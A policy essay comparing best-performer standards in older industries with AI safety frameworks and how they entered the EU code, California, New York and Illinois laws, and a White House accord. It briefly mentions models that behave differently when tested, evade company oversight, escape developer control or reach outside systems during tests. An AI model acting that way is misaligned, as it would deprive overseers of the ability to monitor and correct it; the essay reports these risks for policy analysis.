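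The distinction matters because two plants with the same equipment can emit very different amounts. Suppose the six best plants in the example all use a certain filter, but so do some of the plants that emit 30 units. A limit that every plant with the filter could meet would be 30, while the best six average 13. In 2001 the court sided with the Sierra Club and held that the minimum had to reflect what the best plants achieved.

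Companies have reasonable objections too. The EPA can consider the cost of matching the best plants in the second step, but not when it sets the minimum. A plant may also be clean because it has clean raw materials nearby, which other plants can't copy. And if the EPA ranks plants separately for each pollutant, a company may have to match one group on mercury and another on lead, even if no single plant does both. The EPA can reduce some of these problems by putting unlike plants in separate categories, but each new category is another chance to argue for a weaker limit.

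A review may achieve little unless some plant finds a better method. If the plants over the limit in the example cut their emissions just enough to meet it, the best six would emit 10, 12, 12, 13, 13 and 13 units. Recalculating the limit would then give about 12.2, barely below the old one. The rule is good at bringing poor performers up to the level of the best, but any improvement in the best has to come from something else.

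### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan tried to solve that problem for energy efficiency. Efficiency is not safety, and buyers will pay for it, but the programme shows what can happen when a government bases its standards on the best product. According to *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025), the government has set targets since 1998 based on the most efficient product on the market and on expected technical progress. Manufacturers have between three and ten years to meet them. The programme now covers 32 types of product.

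A target applies to the average of what a company ships, so the company can keep selling some less efficient models. Suppose the target for air conditioners is 5.0. A company that ships 3,000 units rated 5.6 and 2,000 rated 4.1 averages 5.0, so it complies. That flexibility would be less acceptable in a safety standard, because a very safe boiler does not protect the people near a dangerous one.

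The early results were impressive. ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation centre, found that the average efficiency of small wall-mounted air conditioners rose by 67.8 per cent between 1997 and 2004. Kim compares the improvements with what officials had expected:

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
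| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

Small air conditioners did not beat expectations in this period, although Kim writes that every category did. Their new target had looked modest. It was only 3 to 4 per cent above the best product of 2005, according to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*. Manufacturers may already have made the easier improvements.

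Beating a forecast is also weak evidence that the programme caused the improvement. Officials set the air conditioner target after talking to interested parties, who may have preferred a forecast that was easy to beat, and some products would have improved anyway. Kainou (2006), in *Quantitative Policy Evaluation of the Top Runner Method Household Appliance Efficiency Standards*, also urged the government to compare costs and benefits before choosing which appliances to regulate.

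Officials also needed to revise how they measured efficiency. The original air conditioner test averaged efficiency in cooling and heating. A manufacturer could improve its score on this test without saving a household as much electricity as the score suggested. ECCJ describes a new measure that covers efficiency over the whole year and accounts for models that can vary their output.

### What the successful standards had in common

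The boiler code, the Clean Air Act rule, Top Runner, and the standards for workplace chemicals and car seats all recorded existing practice.

| Standard | Reference practice | What it measures | Planned revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | Safer methods already in use | Pressure, compared with bursting pressure | Committee meets at least every two years |
| Clean Air Act rule | Average of the best 12 per cent | Emissions | Review at least every eight years |
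| Top Runner | Best product, plus expected progress | Energy efficiency | Target year three to ten years ahead |
| 1971 exposure limits | Roughly what industry already achieved | Concentration in the air | None in the law |
| 1967 seat rule | Less than existing seats could withstand | Turning force on the seat back | None |

Having a measurable quantity was not enough for a standard to raise safety. Inspectors could measure solvents in factory air, and engineers could rank car seats by strength. Regulators could have based the seat rule on the strongest 12 per cent of seats, though these might not have been the safest, given the doubts about stiff seats. They instead chose a figure that every seat already passed. Knowing that a standard is based on industry practice therefore tells us little about how strict it is, because its designers still have to choose which practice to use.

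Planned revision was not enough either. As with the exposure limits, a new version helps only if it also reaches the law.

### Could AI developers be ranked?

A best-performer rule for AI would need a measure for ranking developers, and plausible measures exist for some safeguards. Independent testers could try the same set of tricks for obtaining weapons instructions on each company's model and record how often they work. They could also record how many hours a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards. A regulator could then use the results to set a minimum standard, much as the EPA does with emissions.

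However, METR found only twelve companies with frontier safety frameworks, so the best 12 per cent would be fewer than two companies. Under the Clean Air Act's rule for small categories, the regulator would average the best five, which is 42 per cent of the field, so the minimum could be close to ordinary practice. Using only the best one or two would be stricter, but it would give those companies a great deal of influence over their competitors' rules.

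The scores would also be less stable than emissions. A plant that emits 13 units this year will probably emit about the same next year if it runs the same way. A model that resists 98 per cent of attacks this year may resist far fewer once somebody publishes a new trick. Testers would need to keep changing the attacks, which would make results harder to compare over time. They would also have to check that a model still answers legitimate questions, or a company could get a perfect score with a model that refuses everything.

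Resistance to misuse is only part of safety. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested. Boiler engineers could learn which joints failed from hundreds of explosions a year, and they could measure the strength of steel by breaking a sample. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a regulator could rank companies on how well their safeguards resist known attacks, but not yet on how likely their models are to cause a disaster.

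## How did AI companies' safety frameworks enter codes and laws?

The people who drafted the main AI safety rules worked largely from safety frameworks that companies had already published. None of these rules ranks developers by performance, whereas the Clean Air Act rule ranks plants that way. One company published a framework as an experiment, and little more than two years later publishing one was a legal duty in California.

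### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a framework in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. No law required either document, and each company could rewrite its own at any time.

At a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks as part of a pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR. The pledge extended a practice that only a few companies had already adopted. It was voluntary and carried no penalty. By December 2025 METR listed only twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not yet published one.

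### What METR's comparison can prove

METR published its first comparison of AI companies' safety frameworks in August 2024, covering three. The December 2025 version covered twelve and included matching passages from the EU's code of practice and California's law. The matches are some evidence that officials copied the companies, but they do not prove it.

METR supports its counts with extracts from the frameworks, some much firmer than others. The nine companies it counts as having capability thresholds include xAI, whose framework outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize", and Magic, which called its capability levels "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests later. Even a firm statement proves only that the company published it, not that staff do what it describes.

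When a framework matches a code or law, the drafters may have copied the companies, or both may have drawn on METR's original idea. A company may also have copied the code, since some had updated their frameworks by December 2025. The drafters' own explanations are better evidence than a match, and lawmakers in California and New York gave one.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act describes these duties in general terms. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code with the details, which it released on 10 July 2025.

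The experts' statement introduces the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The statement describes several rounds of drafting, with comments from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. A company that signs the chapter commits to a framework much like those companies already had. The company must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier requires, assign responsibility within the company and explain how it will revise the framework.

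The chapter also contains duties that go beyond METR's nine elements:

- The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached.
- It must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by the rules, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.
- Before release, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.
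- Whenever it updates the framework, it must record what it changed and why.

The reference practice is more demanding than the average company's. Signatories agree that they will often have to use methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So if one developer invents a better test, the others may have to match it. The drafters also wanted to let companies depart from the usual methods. A company that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently should receive credit for advancing the state of the art, and others should consider adopting its method.

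CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as an outline of "state-of-the-art practices". Both descriptions can be right, because a minimum standard for all developers can be based on what the best developers do.

The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

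The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. Under Article 55, a company can rely on the code to show that it complies until a harmonised standard is available. Only harmonised standards, not the code, give a company the presumption of conformity. A company that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

The Act also sets the penalties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

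### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, and called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), this led to an expert working group, whose report emphasised alignment with leading safety practices. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

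The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". It added that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. This is direct evidence that lawmakers took the general idea from the companies, but not that they copied any particular requirement.

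The law's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or begun to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. It must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Most of METR's elements have a counterpart among the law's duties:

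| METR's element | Closest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe how it defines thresholds and assesses models against them |
| Security of model weights | Describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes and transfers |
| Deployment safeguards | Describe how it applies safeguards in response to its assessments |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model |
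| Conditions for halting development | None |
| Full elicitation | None |
| Timing of tests | No schedule, but it must publish a summary of its assessments by the time it releases a model |
| Accountability | Describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors |
| Updating | Describe how it revises the framework, and review it at least once a year |

Eight of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had set conditions for halting development, but lawmakers did not include such conditions among the ten subjects that SB 53 requires a framework to address. Half of the twelve also treated AI that automates AI research as a risk to track, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not list it. A company can keep either practice in its framework, but SB 53 does not require competitors to adopt it.

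The law also covers matters outside METR's list. The framework must address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those internal risks, usually every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees from retaliation if they disclose serious dangers.

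Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Before SB 53 introduced this penalty, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked criticism.

### How common practice becomes a legal reference

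The first of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. SB 53 does not define "industry-consensus best practices," so a developer has to identify them from what its competitors do or from documents that describe those practices, such as METR's comparison and the Frontier Model Forum's reports.

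Suppose most large developers test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and repeat the test after every major update. Developer A writes in its framework that it follows this practice. SB 53 requires developer A to comply with its own framework, so it now has a legal duty to run both tests. If it later drops the repeat test, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

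Developer B writes that it tests only once, before release. B has probably still complied with the law, which requires it to describe its approach but does not clearly require it to adopt what others do. But an official or a customer can now compare its framework with A's and ask about the missing test. If someone sues B for negligence after an accident, the plaintiff's lawyers can make the same comparison in court.

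The wording has the same effect when common practice is weak. If nearly every developer tested only once, B could cite the consensus in its defence, and a developer that tested twice would gain no legal advantage. SB 53 allows developers to do better, and it encourages but does not require them to make disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices".

Some critics of SB 53 also wanted to start from industry practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce binding standards. The advocacy group suggests that these standards could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. An agency would then select the practices, whereas under SB 53 each developer describes its own approach. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California as trusting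 companies to design suitable practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the state's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the spring of 2025. That November, Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as requiring reasonable safeguards and prohibiting companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that lawmakers had agreed to amend the act in January, when they returned, to make changes she had requested.

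The text that replaced the whole article in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about "industry best practice" almost word for word, along with California's definitions and ten subjects. Its framework and transparency duties omit the earlier bill's instruction about unreasonable risks. New York clearly copied another state's law rather than a company's document, so practices that a few companies had devised for themselves reached New York through California.

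New York also tightened California's wording slightly. Under the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law asks how it "approaches" each one. A general statement of policy might satisfy California's wording, but New York's more clearly requires an account of what the company does.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled substantially on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

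| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended | July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Notable additions | | Incident reports within 72 hours; a register of large developers | Yearly independent audit |

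The Attorney General enforces these penalties in all three states. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* adds a penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to register. Large developers in New York must also disclose their main owners and share the cost of the office that oversees them.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because frontier developers operate across the country. A single template spares companies from satisfying several sets of rules, as boiler makers had to before the ASME code. But two of the states started from the first one's text, so the similar laws do not represent three independent judgements about what works.

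### From the rules back to the companies

Companies now write frameworks partly to satisfy rules that grew out of earlier frameworks. In November 2025, METR (2025) released a framework template that any developer could fill in. METR based it mainly on the EU code, and less on SB 53 and its own list of common elements. METR warned that it did not consider the template state of the art, did not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and would recommend something different if there were no regulations to satisfy.

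A small developer with no safety specialists could still save a lot of work by using the template. If many did, the next survey of company practice would show more agreement than before. Some of that agreement would come from the template, but someone might take it as a sign that the industry had tested the methods and settled on them.

The EU code could also enter American law directly. A separate Illinois bill, as introduced, would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the code's safety rules.

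### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

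*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee the other three layers.

Much of this was already in the frameworks. Most of them covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and METR found some form of internal and outside oversight in all twelve. The accord is more specific about who should check. It also has the companies make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so this provision responds to new evidence as well as existing practice.

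The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
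| 31 December 2026 | Announce which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

Because these are "internal" standards, each company apparently writes its own minimum. The list does not set a level of safety or name an outside body to approve the standards. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

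All of this is voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report from the news site Semafor that calls the accord "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but says that questions remain.

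State law could nevertheless make some of these promises enforceable. If a large developer includes its new minimum standards in the framework it publishes in California, it will have to follow them or risk a penalty. The six companies also plan to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards and best practices. Whatever they agree on would be an obvious candidate for an "industry-consensus best practice" under SB 53. The accord also raises the possibility that governments will eventually turn its measures into law.

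### One element from text to text

The wording on capability thresholds changed as it moved from a company's policy into codes and laws.

| Text | What it contains on thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons such as biological ones |
| METR's list | Levels at which abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations" |
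| EU code | Tiers of risk that the company defines by capability and that "are measurable", including at least one the model has not reached |
| SB 53 | A description of how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |
| New York's law | The same subject, but the company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" it |
| White House accord | A commitment to monitor capabilities, with no threshold in the published summaries |

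Anthropic defined its threshold by an ability and tied it to a response. METR had to describe nine companies' thresholds at once, so it kept the link to a response but left out the particular abilities. The EU's drafters also kept the link, and made the thresholds harder to avoid. Microsoft had chosen qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, but the code requires measurable tiers. It also requires a tier that the model has not reached, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve.

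SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and its safeguards separately, and lets the company choose both. One developer could set its threshold at the point where a model can help a student make a known pathogen, and another at the point where a model can help an expert invent a new one. Both could meet the duty to describe their approach, but the second would allow a far more capable model before adding safeguards.

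Companies' own definitions of severe harm had varied, but California's lawmakers gave the thresholds a common purpose. They defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

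The law also has a counterpart to the baseline that company thresholds use to judge whether a model gives dangerous help. A tester has to compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it. Suppose an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon without AI, and each new model raises the chance by one percentage point. If the tester always compares a new model with the previous one, every model looks almost harmless, even though the chance has reached 11 per cent by the tenth.

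OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. SB 53 excludes the risk from public information only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that a competitor's model already provides the same information.

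## Do the AI rules fix how safe developers must be, or only what they must document?

The new AI rules specify documents and procedures in some detail but mostly let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU code of practice is stricter than the state laws because it requires some of a developer's methods and safeguards to meet an outside standard. If lock-in is happening in AI, it is therefore more likely to affect developers' documents and procedures than their level of safety. Companies also keep rewriting their frameworks, which raises the opposite worry that too little is fixed.

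### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Under the EU code's central duty, a company that signs may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the code gives no maximum probability of a disaster. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the company must describe and justify these criteria and include a safety margin, in case its tests miss something or people get round its safeguards.

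Suppose two developers each estimate that releasing a model would create a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100 people. If one has set its limit at 1 in 10,000 and holds the model back, while the other has set its limit at 1 in 500 and releases it, both have followed their own criteria. The European Commission could still challenge the second company, since the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But officials would need their own view of how much risk is acceptable, because the code does not set a level.

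California's law and the two state laws modelled on it leave even more to developers, who have to describe their thresholds and then follow what they wrote.

The EU code specifies more of the risks itself. Every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's framework did not track manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

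| Subject in the EU code | What sets the requirement |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The developer, which must justify its choice |
| Risks to assess | Four that the code names, plus any others the developer identifies |
| Quality of tests and risk estimates | The state of the art |
| Protection against theft of a model | At least a defined strength of attacker |
| Exemptions from some duties | Comparison with another model |

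### A minimum level for security

The code's clearest outside measure concerns theft of a model's weights. At a minimum, a signatory's security must be designed to stop outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The code also lists precautions, such as 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months on who can reach the weights, but a company can replace many of these with others that achieve the same objective. The required level of security is therefore fairly firm, while companies have some choice in how they reach it. This is the reverse of the scooter standard, which insisted on testing brakes by hand.

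Even a fixed security level can become outdated. If AI tools let three people do the work of ten, many more groups could mount an attack of this strength. The code partly allows for this, because a company must also consider other attackers it expects and the capabilities of its own models. But the €1 million figure could stay in place after the reasons for it no longer hold, as OSHA's exposure limits did.

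The code doesn't require this protection for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is sensible, since a thief could get the better model for free. But it also means one developer can end another's security duty by releasing the weights of a more capable model, however dangerous that release is.

### The state of the art

The code's "state of the art" requirement covers signatories' tests and how they model and estimate risk. The code defines best practice as the methods that developers themselves accept as best at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. This strongly protects against locking in incumbents' practices, because signatories could in principle have to match a test that university researchers had invented and no company had used.

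However, the requirement covers how well a company measures a risk but doesn't limit how much risk it may accept. A developer might use the best available test and find that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon from 1 to 5 per cent. The developer would still have to decide for itself whether 5 per cent was too high. Under the Clean Air Act rule, by contrast, the best plants' emissions determine how much other plants may emit.

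Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, that neither the AI Act nor the code explains which methods count as state of the art, how to settle competing claims or when expectations should rise. They propose that a method should qualify only if developers can adopt it, its burden is in proportion to its benefits, and outsiders can check the claims about it. A developer's secret test that supposedly caught twice as many dangerous abilities could not qualify until independent researchers could examine it. The Future Society's summary of their memo (2026) recommends that the EU's AI Office keep a register of methods that currently qualify.

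Without such a process, the easiest evidence of the state of the art is what the leading companies do, and much of the code already has precedents in their practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the measures it examined. It did not assess whether the companies complied with those measures, so the passages are evidence that the practices were familiar but not that they worked.

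### Comparing a new model with an old one

The code lets a company do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company doesn't need independent outside tests of the risk in question. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company also must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

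A reference model must normally have passed the code's full assessment. But a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

A comparison like this can show that a new model is no worse than an old one, but not that either is safe. Suppose 20 out of 100 known tricks get the old model to give dangerous instructions, and nobody has investigated whether that is acceptable. A new model with the same abilities would pass if 18 of the tricks worked on it. If all the available reference models have weak safeguards, every model that resembles them also passes. There may be no evidence against the old models only because nobody looked hard for it.

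The damage is probably limited. A model that skipped part of the assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next model, so companies can't easily build a long chain of small increases. Companies also can't use models from early 2025 as references for the most capable new models, which score well above them. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

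### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 includes a similar comparison with competitors. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, find that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

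The reasoning is sound for one company, but it can leave several companies stuck at a higher level of risk. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. If both have good safeguards, the chance of a serious attack in a given year is 1 per cent. If either lacks them, the chance is 5 per cent, because attackers use the unprotected model.

| | B has safeguards | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has safeguards | 1% | 5% |
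| A has none | 5% | 5% |

Once B drops its safeguards, A's safeguards no longer reduce the risk, so A can drop them too without raising it. But then B can't reduce the risk by restoring its own, because attackers would switch to A's model. Both companies have to restore their safeguards to bring the risk back to 1 per cent. This resembles the problem of developers who would all prefer a better test but will not switch alone, and it could keep a weak practice in place even without a standard.

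OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor should prevent a complete collapse in safeguards, as long as OpenAI keeps the promise and judges the competitor's safeguards correctly. A regulator that only required each company to be no worse than the others would lack this protection.

### What established risk management would add

AI companies' safety frameworks leave out several parts of the general risk management methods used in older industries. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, including ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

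One missing part is an explicit risk tolerance, which states how likely a given harm is allowed to be. In aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft. AI companies' thresholds usually describe an AI system's abilities rather than the likelihood of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies seldom explained why they had chosen a threshold or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm.

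Without that link, it is hard to know whether two thresholds warrant equal caution. Suppose a model that reaches a company's top biological threshold creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, and one that reaches its top cyber threshold creates a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths. The expected loss is 100 deaths at the biological threshold and one death at the cyber threshold. If the company calls both levels "critical", it may apply equally strong safeguards to very different dangers.

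Another gap is systematic hazard identification. Most of the frameworks begin with a fixed list of catastrophic risks, while under ISO 31000 an organisation searches for risks by considering their sources, the events that might follow and the people who might be harmed. Engineers have detailed techniques for this. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team goes through a chemical plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the flow were too high, too low or reversed. Researchers have done little to test whether such techniques work for frontier AI. Meta's framework comes closer than most to systematic hazard identification because it includes workshops with outside experts and scenarios of how attackers might use a model.

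The standards also stress checking whether existing safeguards work, which only some of the frameworks include. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), illustrates why this matters. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content, and revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result.

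The companies' frameworks are better than the standards in some ways. They name particular dangers and connect test results to decisions such as withholding a model, whereas ISO 31000 does not prescribe specific tests. Anthropic and Microsoft first look for early signs of a dangerous ability and investigate further if they find any, which general risk standards rarely include. Some companies give a model tools and other help during a test, so the result is closer to what users could achieve with it. Companies also revise their frameworks often, while ISO reviews its standards every five years.

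Following ISO 31000 would not fix a level of safety either, because the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria. A company would mainly have to explain its choice. The EU code already requires that explanation, and also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to search for risks beyond the fixed four. These requirements go further than most frameworks did, which supports the prediction in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the code would move developers towards safer practices.

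Other gaps are harder to close. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes between questions that scientists have not settled, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and agreed methods that companies have not implemented. The paper notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A rule could require such a list now, even though the methods for producing one are immature.

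A numerical limit on catastrophes would be much harder. AI companies lack the kind of failure data that exists for aircraft parts, so a company that claimed its model would cause less than one disaster per billion hours would be guessing. A rough estimate with its assumptions stated would still be more useful than a threshold with no estimate to support it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a useful test of whether standards should be based on current practice. Its 186 pages set out the argument for each conclusion claim by claim. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three dangers the report covers: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list omits cyberattacks and manipulation, which the EU code requires signatories to assess.

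*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the first of these for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

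This kind of reassurance will not last as models improve. If a factory's workers are healthy because it hardly uses any solvent, their health is weak evidence that the ventilation works.

The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential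 information that could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

These reviews cover only one company, and METR is not a detached observer, since it helped start the practice of publishing frameworks. They still give a reason to treat the form and the level differently. Requiring a detailed report and an outside review looks worthwhile, because the reviewers noticed weaknesses that readers of the public version could not have seen. But accepting Anthropic's current methods as proof that a model is safe would be a mistake. OpenAI also announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

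### Companies keep changing their frameworks

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared leading companies' frameworks with the EU code in November 2025. All five frameworks it listed were versions from April 2025 or later. Some changes since then have strengthened companies' commitments, and others have weakened them.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its unilateral commitments to pause |
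| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Revises its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces safety cases, and reviews before staff use a model and before its release |

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about a model's risks, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized this change. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate and, in his view, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he said had no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models.

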